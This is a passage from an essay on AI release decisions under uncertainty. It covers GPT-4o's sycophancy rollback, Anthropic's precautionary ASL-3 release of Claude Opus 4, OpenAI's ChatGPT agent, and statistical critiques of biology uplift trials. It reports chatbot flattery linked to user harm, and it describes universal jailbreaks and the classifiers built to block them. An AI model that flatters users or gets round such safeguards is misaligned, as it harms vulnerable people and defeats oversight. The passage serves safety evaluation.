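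A stopping rule would have to protect individuals as well as the whole group. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers; participants used it only to report technical faults. For the group, the developer should decide before the trial how large a rise in dependence or crises would end it, and give someone with no stake in the launch the power to enforce that limit. Checking the results every week also raises the chance of a false alarm. With four weekly checks, each using the usual 5% standard of significance, a harmless update has about a 13% chance of failing at least one. Researchers can correct for this by making each check stricter, but a developer might reasonably tolerate some false alarms, since each would delay the release by only a few weeks.

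### OpenAI's practice since the rollback

After the rollback, OpenAI committed to treating problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It added sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some updates early. These changes directly address the mistake of April 2025, but OpenAI did not commit to a minimum length for user tests, so a short alpha phase could still miss harm that takes a month to develop.

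The rollback did not end concern about GPT-4o, since it only returned users to an earlier version of the model. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026 linked long ChatGPT conversations in 2025 to at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting. Some of the cases involved other models, and such links do not prove that a chatbot caused the deaths. People had filed at least 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over harm allegedly involving GPT-4o.

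OpenAI has since retired the model. It says that GPT-5 cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds, and that its newer models follow safety policy in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. It has also consulted more than 80 licensed experts on a new test of how models respond to distress. Digital Trends cites outside research that supports some of the claimed progress, by the City University of New York and King's College London on GPT-5.2 and by the nonprofit Transluce on GPT-5.6 Sol. Tests with simulated users can reveal a dangerous answer quickly, but they can't show whether real users become lonelier over a month.

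OpenAI launched a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers on 18 August 2026. This version is not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user (Elgan, 2026, *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*). Elgan takes this as an admission that OpenAI could make the adult version safer and chooses not to. In October, the child-safety group Common Sense Media published its tests of the teen version, which found failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reports that promised safeguards did not work as OpenAI had described.

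OpenAI has delayed at least one release partly over emotional harm. It planned to introduce an "adult mode", which would allow erotic text conversations, in December 2025, but moved it to the first quarter of 2026 and later postponed it indefinitely. According to The Insider's *WSJ*, a Russian-language summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting, OpenAI's advisory council on well-being unanimously opposed the plan in January. One member warned that vulnerable users could form a deep attachment to a chatbot that then encouraged suicide. At one stage, OpenAI's system for estimating age had mistaken about 12% of minors for adults.

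OpenAI's official reason for the delay was that other work had priority, although it added that getting adult mode right would take more time. The Journal attributed the delay partly to the internal objections and technical problems. In its account, the case for waiting was based on expert judgement and the age check's error rate. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a trial to settle whether adult mode is safe, or a result that would allow its release.

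## The release of Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025

Instead of delaying a model's release, a developer can release it under stricter safeguards as a precaution and keep studying it. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, its most advanced model at the time.

At the time, Anthropic's policy used AI Safety Levels. All of Anthropic's earlier models had level 2 (ASL-2) protections, such as training to refuse dangerous requests. Level 3 (ASL-3) required much stronger defences against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. These defences were required for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic announced that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 could do this. It applied ASL-3 anyway,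 and said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed the model was below the threshold.

### The uplift trial

Part of the evidence came from a human trial described in Anthropic's system card, the technical report published with the model. Participants, whom Anthropic hired through two contracting companies, had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had eight to ten people. One group could use only the internet. The others could also use a version without safeguards of either Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time. Specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

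| Group | Average score | Ratio to the internet-only group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| Internet and Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Plans written with Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high on average (a ratio of 2.53), but this doesn't measure how much more likely the people who wrote them were to succeed. A plan can get many steps right and still fail because of one wrong step, and every participant made at least one critical error.

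Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more a significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic decided it was too close to 2.8 to rule out the need for ASL-3.

With so few participants, that was the right way to read the result. Anthropic does not explain what its ± figures measure. If they are standard deviations, the reading that makes the trial most precise, and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from slightly under 2 to more than 3.5. The internet-only group's score affects the ratio most because it is the divisor. If one person in that group had scored 27 points lower, the group would have averaged 22% and the ratio would have been almost 2.9. Anthropic also does not say whether it assigned people to groups at random.

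Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that the upper threshold, five times a baseline of 25%, would have required a score of 125%. Anthropic's alternative test was a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it would have required a score of 105%. Unless the rubric allowed scores above 100%, the trial could have shown that Opus 4 was acceptable but not that it was dangerous.

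Ho and Berg could not tell where the thresholds had come from, and Anthropic did not publish the rubric. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn that the trial may be of limited value if outsiders cannot examine its methods. Some secrecy is reasonable because a rubric for a good weapons plan is itself dangerous, and Anthropic did share its full assessment with its outside testers. It had also done more than most of its competitors. In *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven developers, the Future of Life Institute credits only Anthropic with such a trial, although Ho and Berg mention one by Meta for Llama 3.

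Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that a controlled trial is hard to interpret unless the researchers specify the threshold beforehand. Anthropic had a threshold of 2.8 but treated a result below it as a reason for caution. I don't fault the caution, but a company with that much discretion could also excuse a result slightly above the threshold.

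### How Anthropic reached its decision

The other evidence was mixed. Deloitte's experts questioned Opus 4 over three days and found that it substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Anthropic also ran two automated virology tasks, treating a score below 50% as reassuring and one above 80% as a sign that the model needed ASL-3. Given five attempts, Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. It beat human experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than Anthropic's previous model and well below the worrying level of 27.

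According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), preparations began before any of these results existed. When Anthropic released its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it found that the model was far enough below the threshold but that later models might soon not be. It therefore decided to build the ASL-3 protections for its next leading model whether or not it had established that they were needed.

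The Opus 4 results neither showed that the model had crossed the threshold nor ruled it out. Anthropic could have kept testing before release, but it observed that a model's status takes longer to determine as the model gets closer to a threshold, and the safeguards were ready. Anthropic also had to establish that Opus 4 did not need the stricter ASL-4 protections, and it judged that the model was still far from that level. It then released Opus 4 under ASL-3 and continued the evaluation.

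Anthropic called the stricter safeguards a precautionary step. But its policy required them for any model that had crossed a threshold or that Anthropic had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below it. Anthropic seems to have had little choice about the safeguards once it wanted to release Opus 4 without settling whether the model had crossed the threshold.

The policy left Anthropic more room to judge how much uncertainty to accept with Sonnet 4, which it released under ASL-2. The trial supports this decision, since the confidence interval for a ratio of 1.70 stays below 2.8 on the same assumptions. But the participants used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the final one. Sonnet 4 also scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks, in the middle range where Anthropic's rules called for more evaluation. Anthropic planned further tests but did not expect them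 to change its mind.

Ho and Berg, of the research institute Epoch AI, concluded that the tests at the time did not provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. They still found the Opus 4 decision largely justified because the tests did not rule out that possibility.

### What the safeguards do and what they cost

The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful information. At launch they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop "universal jailbreaks", prompting methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a subject. Anthropic believes a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a weapon, so an occasional harmful answer should matter less than a jailbreak that keeps working.

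Anthropic also added slower monitoring of past conversations and offered rewards of up to $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak. It put more than 100 security controls in place to protect the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which would slow the theft of files as large as the weights.

The classifiers sometimes block legitimate questions, and biologists are the most likely to notice. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes an experiment in which retraining a classifier against new attacks raised the share of wrongly blocked questions in a set of advanced biology problems from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic expected wrongful blocks to affect only a small part of its overall traffic. Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption, but they must undergo manual vetting and accept continued monitoring.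 The classifiers also require extra computing power, which Anthropic describes only as "moderate".

The evidence that the safeguards work is encouraging but indirect. In a public challenge, 339 people got an earlier system to answer one forbidden question about chemical weapons, but only four got answers to all eight, and they spent about 50 hours each on average. The classifiers Anthropic deployed for Opus 4 were smaller and wrongly blocked fewer requests, so they may have been easier to defeat. Anthropic expected an effective public jailbreak to exist on up to 10–20% of days.

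Anthropic also ran a human trial of the safeguards, with 24 novices in three groups of eight. Those who had a protected model and a known jailbreak did about as well as those with only the internet, and much worse than those with an unprotected model. With groups this small, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and Anthropic warned that other jailbreaks might help more.

### OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent

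OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company would treat the system as "High" in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

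OpenAI relied on automated tests and expert judgement and did not report an uplift trial. On ten very hard biology questions that required searching the scientific literature, the agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. It did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments. Seven experts each spent three to five hours with an unrestricted version. They thought it could help substantially, especially people with laboratory experience, but that its mistakes could also set a semi-experienced person back by months.

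OpenAI's previous models had already been close to the High level, and it reasoned that several improvements could together take a model across that threshold even if each looked minor. This reasoning addresses a weakness in its release of GPT-2, when it compared each version mainly with the one before.

The UK's AI Security Institute also tested OpenAI's safeguards and found seven universal attacks, all of which OpenAI fixed before the release, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. This is better evidence than a company's own assurance, though it does not rule out other attacks. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, conceded that he could not say for sure whether the system enabled severe biological harm, but thought that releasing it without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", according to Fortune (2025). *Risky Business*, an assessment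 by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the precautionary approach but left open whether the safeguards would prevent misuse.

The treatment soon became routine. OpenAI used nearly the same wording for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in its next flagship release, and in August 2026 it treated new versions of GPT-5.6 as High in both biology and cybersecurity.

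### From proving danger to proving protection

A developer can avoid a delay by applying stricter safeguards as a precaution, but it then has to show that those safeguards would hold if the model were dangerous, instead of showing that the model is harmless. The developer largely decides for itself what counts as holding. Anthropic's policy required safeguards that were "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. The company took this to mean significant obstacles on the most likely routes to a weapon. It acknowledged that stricter interpretations were possible and wrote that it could not yet make confident numerical estimates of the risk.

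The best reply is that safeguards are much easier to test than a model's danger. A skilled attacker can find a weakness within days, and the developer can often fix it quickly. Anthropic could retrain and check a classifier in a few hours, though deploying it sometimes took days. An uplift trial may take months and still give an unclear result, as this one did. The weak point is the time before a fix, because Anthropic cannot take back help that someone has already received.

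I worry more that there is much less pressure to pay for a larger trial once Anthropic has released a model under ASL-3, because the result is unlikely to affect the release. The company would keep its existing safeguards if the model turned out to be dangerous and could remove them if it turned out to be harmless, which would save some computing power and inconvenience fewer biologists.

There are still reasons to finish the trial. A large uplift would suggest that the safeguards need to be stronger, and knowing how fast uplift is growing helps a developer prepare for the next threshold. The results would also matter to developers who publish their weights, since anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. Anthropic said that it would continue to evaluate Opus 4 and had funded longer studies of laboratory skills. Ho and Berg suggest running such studies at fixed intervals, perhaps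 every six months, instead of for every model. That seems a good solution, because the studies would go ahead whether or not a release depended on their results.

Anthropic's July 2026 policy still addresses biological risk through safeguards rather than by requiring a delay in release, so a trial like the one for Opus 4 would now mainly inform the choice of safeguards.

The approach also depends on having a suitable safeguard ready in time. A classifier can block instructions for making a weapon, but it would not have helped much with GPT-4o's flattery, which appeared in ordinary-looking conversations. If the safeguard is not ready, the developer may have to slow down anyway, as OpenAI did with Astra.

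## Laboratory trials of biological risk and the time they take

Participants in Anthropic's Opus 4 trial wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon but did not have to carry them out. Laboratory work also takes practical skill, such as keeping cells alive and noticing when they look unhealthy. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and find hard to put into words.

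AI models do well on written questions about such work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the leading model scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of specialised questions about laboratory problems, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own areas. To find out whether a novice with such a model could do the work, researchers have to put novices in a laboratory and see how far they get.

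*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind so far. Novices with AI were no more likely to finish the main tasks than novices with only the internet. But hardly anyone in either group finished them, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Developers had released newer models by the time the results came out.

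### Eight weeks at the bench

Most of the researchers worked for Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They recruited participants around Boston through universities, social media and community events, and accepted only those with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. About 81% of the participants were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. The participants were therefore fairly similar to the people Anthropic had in mind for its ASL-3 threshold.

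The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before the random assignment. The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants earned an hourly wage plus a bonus for completing the trial.

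The five tasks were measuring small amounts of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Together they resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers chose a virus that does not cause disease and kept the tasks separate. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could attempt each task as often as they liked.

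The trial's primary endpoint, the outcome the researchers named in advance as its main test, was completing three of the tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The people who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from. Twenty-five participants, split almost equally between the groups, left early or missed too many sessions, and the researchers counted them as not finishing.

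Other results were more favourable to AI. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, though this fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also reached that goal about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them.

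Because so few people finished, the researchers combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI would multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. This analysis uses much more of the data than the primary endpoint, but it deserves more caution because the researchers chose it after the trial.

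The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, was one of the trial's three funders, and staff from several AI companies helped design and run it. A result of "no significant difference" suits those companies. But the funders had no authority over the design, an outside review board approved the protocol, and the researchers have published their analysis code.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no uplift"

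A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if that effect exists. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the main tasks. In a separate survey, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Both the assumed and the predicted rates were higher than the novices' actual completion rates.

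With a completion rate of only 6.6% in the internet group, AI would have needed a very large effect to show up. For 80% power at the usual two-sided 5% level of significance, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²

where p is the success rate without AI and q is the rate with it. If p is 0.066 and q is 0.22, n comes to about 77, the size of the groups in this trial. So AI would have had to raise the completion rate to about 22%, more than three times the rate without it, for the trial to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The researchers actually used a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement, but this lowers the required rate only to about 20%.

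Trials need far more people to detect smaller effects. To detect a doubling, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group. If the true effect on the main tasks were a 1.4-fold increase, as the researchers estimated for a typical task, the trial would need about 1,640 people in each group, or more than 3,000 novices working in laboratories for eight weeks.

The 95% confidence interval for the primary endpoint has the same problem, since the data are reasonably compatible with AI having cut the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. "No significant difference" means that the researchers could not rule out chance, so a developer who cites the trial as evidence of no uplift is claiming more than the data support.

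The trial does provide evidence against a very large effect. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends equivalence testing for results like this one, in which researchers first choose the largest uplift they would accept, then test whether the data rule out anything larger. The paper gives a fivefold increase as an example of an effect worth worrying about. The upper end of the interval here is 2.62, so a fivefold increase looks very unlikely for these models and tasks, but the trial cannot rule out a doubling.

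Hong and colleagues did not set such a limit in advance, and the right limit isn't obvious. If 1,000 novices attempted these tasks, an increase from 6.6% to 9.2% would mean 92 successes instead of 66. Those 26 extra people would still have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and connect the steps, all of which the trial left out. But even a small increase in the number of capable people matters when one success could cause an epidemic.

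### The other trials

Before 2025, researchers mostly tested whether AI helped people plan or answer questions. Chan and colleagues describe a 2024 OpenAI study with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically insignificant improvement over the internet. That year RAND, an American research organisation, reported on 15 teams that planned biological attacks with or without AI. It found no significant difference in how viable their plans were. RAND used models from the summer of 2023, so both results are now mainly of historical interest.

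The Los Alamos pilot, a laboratory study by Romero-Severson and colleagues, had ten participants, and the difference between its groups narrowed when people could try twice. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had also carried out hands-on studies. Hong and colleagues describe the earlier work as rare and either small or short.

Results on computer-based tasks look very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They estimated that people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet. In Amazon's study, the largest, Gupta and colleagues had 527 participants write attack plans in one of four areas and found no material uplift in biology.

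| Trial | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 | Written tasks on biological threats | At most a mild gain, not significant |
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Planning a biological attack | No significant difference in viability |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025 | 10 | Three-day laboratory task, with help when stuck | 4 of 5 finished with AI and 3 of 5 without, after two attempts |
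| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 | Eight weeks of laboratory tasks, without help | 5.2% finished with AI and 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 | Biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate with AI (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | 527, about a quarter in biology | Written attack plans | No material uplift in biology |

The Amazon result depends partly on a demanding definition of "material", which produces few false positives but can miss real effects. An improvement counted only if it was statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple tests and equal to at least a tenth of the scoring scale. It also had to appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch with AI and when they used AI to revise an earlier plan.

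However, the rule did identify a problem with radiological weapons. Amazon says that it retrained the model, updated its content filters and repeated the test before releasing the model more widely, and that the new version no longer exceeded the limits. Although this is the company's own account, it is a useful example of a human trial that finished early enough to change a model before its wider release.

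### Why computer tasks and bench work disagree

On a computer task, the model can often produce the answer itself, and the person only has to pass it on. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often did better than novices using them. But in a laboratory, the person has to carry out the procedure by hand. Both groups in Hong's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because a video can show a technique that is hard to explain in text.

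Novices also have trouble telling good advice from bad. When participants in Hong and colleagues' trial were asked to assemble DNA, the models often gave them incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group placed its first orders sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to order the right things. At Los Alamos, an early version of the study used a ChatGPT model with vision and voice, whose instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have. A trained biologist would notice such errors much sooner.

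The scoring can also hide a benefit from AI. To meet the primary endpoint in the laboratory, a participant had to succeed at each of three tasks. Suppose AI raises the success rate on one task from 55% to 69%, but only 10% of people can do the next task with or without it. If success on the two tasks is independent, the share who complete both rises from 5.5% to 6.9%. A trial with 77 people in each group would almost certainly fail to detect that difference, even though AI helped with the first task.

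The 4.16-fold figure probably comes from a statistical model and not from a simple comparison of scores, since the largest increase that Zhang and colleagues report on any single test is about fourfold. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Ten of the 57 participants did most of the written work, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Despite these weaknesses, even the lower end of the interval, 2.63, is a large effect.

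Both results could well be right. AI already seems to help novices considerably with finding, interpreting and designing things in biology, and much less with work that requires practised manual skill. An attacker needs both, so a developer that tests only written tasks may overestimate how much a novice could achieve. A developer that looks only at who finished the laboratory work may overlook real progress towards finishing.

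Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. They also describe junior researchers using a system called CRISPR-GPT to carry out successful gene-editing experiments. That was not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a trial of novices could underestimate how much AI helps people with a little more experience.

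### How quickly the result aged

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June 2025 | The trial begins, with models including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 |
| 7 August 2025 | Participants gain access to GPT-5 |
| 18 August 2025 | Participants gain access to Claude Opus 4.1 |
| 22 August 2025 | The trial ends |
| By December 2025 | Google DeepMind has released Gemini 3 Pro |
| February 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex |
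| 18 February 2026 | Hong and colleagues publish their results |

At least five new frontier models came out between the first day of the trial and the paper's publication, counting only those the paper mentions. Participants could use two of them during the trial, GPT-5 for the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five days. The other three, one from each company in the trial, came out after it ended.

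The laboratory work took eight weeks, and almost six months passed between the last session and publication. A developer running its own trial could have the main result soon after the last session, without waiting for a finished paper, but it would first need time to recruit people, equip a laboratory and test the tasks.

The usefulness of an old trial for a new decision depends largely on what it found. If novices had done much better with the models of mid-2025, a developer could reasonably expect newer models to help at least as much and could act on that straight away. A finding of little or no uplift goes out of date much faster, because the next model may help with tasks that the last one could not. The older trial can still support a decision to add safeguards, but it is weak evidence for removing them or for releasing a much more capable model without them.

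Some details of an old trial stay useful for longer. Hong and colleagues found that incorrect DNA sequences held participants back. A developer can use automated tests to check whether a new model still makes those mistakes, without recruiting novices. If it doesn't, one of the main reasons for the earlier result no longer applies. Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology systems released since the trial make far fewer of these errors.

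The need for practical laboratory skill may last longer, but it isn't permanent. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which OpenAI's o4-mini-high model wrote instructions that successfully directed a laboratory robot to assemble DNA. According to a critique they also discuss, trials like Hong's understate the danger, and current models can accurately guide someone through recovering a live virus. Accurate guidance is important evidence, but another trial would be needed to establish that a novice could follow it.

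Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial of the current models. When Chan and colleagues reviewed the field in September 2026, they still relied on the trial from the summer of 2025. Developers deciding what to release in late 2026 therefore had no public measurement of how much the current models help novices with laboratory work.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to fill such gaps. Researchers would use earlier trials to work out how uplift rises with a model's scores on automated tests, then predict a new model's uplift from its scores. They would run human trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift exceeded a limit set in advance. The idea is sensible but needs many comparable trials. Existing trials used different tasks, people and measures, so for now a prediction would rest on very little data.

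### When people won't work without AI

An uplift trial needs a control group, and finding people willing to join one is getting harder. The best evidence of this comes from software development, where METR ran two trials of how AI affects experienced programmers' speed. In both trials, the programmers submitted tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

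According to Fortune, the first trial ran from February to June 2025 with 16 developers, who expected AI to speed them up. Their tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. METR began a second trial that August with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI among ten developers who had also been in the first trial, and 4% less among the new recruits. Both confidence intervals ranged from a clear time saving to a 9% slowdown.

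METR considers these later figures unreliable and probably too low. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse.

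Suppose, for example, that a developer's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and that AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. The average saving is 25%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will show a saving of only about 17%. The trial is likely to understate AI's value by more when people find AI more useful.

Novices in a biology laboratory have less reason to refuse to work without AI, because they are not used to doing such work with it. But the problem has begun to appear there too. Hong and colleagues accepted only people willing to join either group, and had to block AI on the internet group's devices and network, including the summaries that search engines now show automatically. Four of the 76 people in that group still reported occasionally using AI to study.

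As AI spreads, it also becomes less clear what the control group represents, because very few people will soon use an internet without AI. Researchers could compare a new model with the AI that people already have, but small increases could then add up unnoticed, as with GPT-2. However artificial a control group without AI becomes, it is still the right choice for testing OpenAI's biology threshold, which is defined relative to the tools of 2021.

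### Better and faster trials

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift trials in biology and other fields. The 16 studies the interviewees discussed had a median of 110 participants, and three were unlikely to be published because of security or commercial secrecy. The main difficulties they described included changing models and shifting baselines.

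One proposed remedy is a shared library of standard tasks, which could save a good deal of time and avoid the problem that weakened Hong's trial. Anyone who reuses the same tasks now knows that about 6.6% of novices finish the main sequence without AI, and can plan the number of participants accordingly or choose an easier endpoint. Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend dividing the work into independent segments, so that someone who fails the first can still attempt the second and every participant provides information about every stage.

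Interviewees also suggested fixing the version of the model for the whole trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which sets out 33 guidelines for such studies, likewise favours fixed versions. Hong and colleagues instead let participants use new models as they came out. This is closer to what a real attacker would do, but makes it harder to tell which model produced the result. A fixed version is better for deciding whether to release a particular model.

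Hong and colleagues preregistered their trial, meaning that they recorded their plan before the data came in. This keeps researchers from quietly choosing the analysis that gives the most convenient answer, and it lets readers see what changed. After the trial, but before learning which results belonged to which group, they lowered the pass mark for producing the virus because participants had received too little material to reach the original one. They also replaced the planned statistical test, which is unsuitable for so few successes. Both changes seem reasonable.

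Some trial plans contain details too dangerous to publish. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes keep a secure register and have independent experts review each plan before the trial begins. When a trial will inform a release decision, the developer should also register how it will respond to each possible result. Otherwise it could follow the analysis plan exactly and still decide afterwards that an awkward finding does not matter.

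The methods papers differ on statistics. Vaccaro and colleagues want trials with at least 95% power and lenient corrections for multiple tests, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines* sets a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, a tenth of the usual 0.05. In a trial the size of Hong's, that would raise the completion rate the AI group needs for a significant result from about 22% to about 28%. Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that formal significance tests make sense for these studies and prefer detailed observations of how AI helps people.

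The stricter level makes sense for a scientific claim that others will build on, but it is a poor default for a safety gate, where missing an effect can do so much harm. Detailed observation is probably the best way to learn which parts of the work AI makes easier, but observing ten people can't show that a model is safe, because ten are too few to rule out even a very large effect.

Reporting standards would help outsiders judge these choices. The STREAM standard by McCaslin and colleagues mainly covers automated tests and gives only preliminary guidance on human trials, but several of its requirements would suit both. Under the standard, developers must report what result would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and how long they had to interpret the results before release. The second requirement is especially useful for slow trials, because a developer that received its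 results the day before a launch would have had little chance to act on them.

A standing pool of volunteers, a method borrowed from medicine, could shorten the wait further. Researchers would screen the volunteers and train them in safety in advance, which would remove much of the delay before a trial. However, each person could take part only once or twice, because after eight weeks in a laboratory they would no longer be a novice, so the pool would constantly need new recruits.

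In a sequential design, researchers check the results at planned points and stop early if the answer is clear. This would not have saved much time in Hong's trial, where everyone started together and most of the useful results came late. The researchers could have enrolled people in three batches, one after another, and stopped after the first if AI had a very large effect. But if they had needed all three, the laboratory work would have taken about six months instead of two.

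A developer could avoid some of that delay by starting the trial before its new model is ready. In the first batch, some participants would use the previous model and others only the internet. Later batches would add the new model and keep an internet-only group. By the time the developer had to decide whether to release the new model, the researchers would know how hard the tasks were and how much the previous model helped. They would still need several weeks to test the new model.

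## Conversational medical AI and the move from simulated to real patients

AI developers were free to release models without waiting for the laboratory trials of biological risk, but the makers of new medical treatments face stricter rules. A review board must approve a study before the first patient takes part, and a company must satisfy a regulator with evidence from such studies before selling a new drug. Google has gone part of the way through this process with AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a conversational AI system that interviews people about their symptoms and suggests what might be wrong. Its first published tests, in January 2024, used actors in place of patients. In April 2025 it began talking to real patients at a clinic in Boston.

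### From old records to routine care

Testing of medical AI usually starts with retrospective validation, in which researchers run the system on past patients' records and compare its answers with what happened to those patients. This is inexpensive and can't hurt anyone, but old records are often tidier than the information a doctor has when seeing a patient. In a silent trial, the system runs on live data, but nobody treating the patients sees its output. Researchers can then see whether the data arrive in time, how often the system fails and how often it disagrees with the clinicians.

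In a supervised pilot, the system's output affects the care of a few patients while a clinician stands ready to step in. A randomised trial compares patients treated with and without the system, and is the first stage that can properly show whether it improves their health. After a hospital adopts the system, staff keep monitoring it because software updates and changes in users' habits can affect how well it works.

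*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each move up this ladder should require acceptance criteria set in advance, named people responsible and a way to go back. It adds that a good silent trial does not by itself justify switching a system on. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people who work at Google, also calls for pass marks between phases, but would set them separately for each application according to its risk.

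Most registered AI studies are still at early stages. In *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, Rokach (2026) sorted 8,532 AI studies on the American register ClinicalTrials.gov by stage, using data up to April 2026.

| Stage | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective validation | 3,259 | 38% |
| Silent evaluation | 1,802 | 21% |
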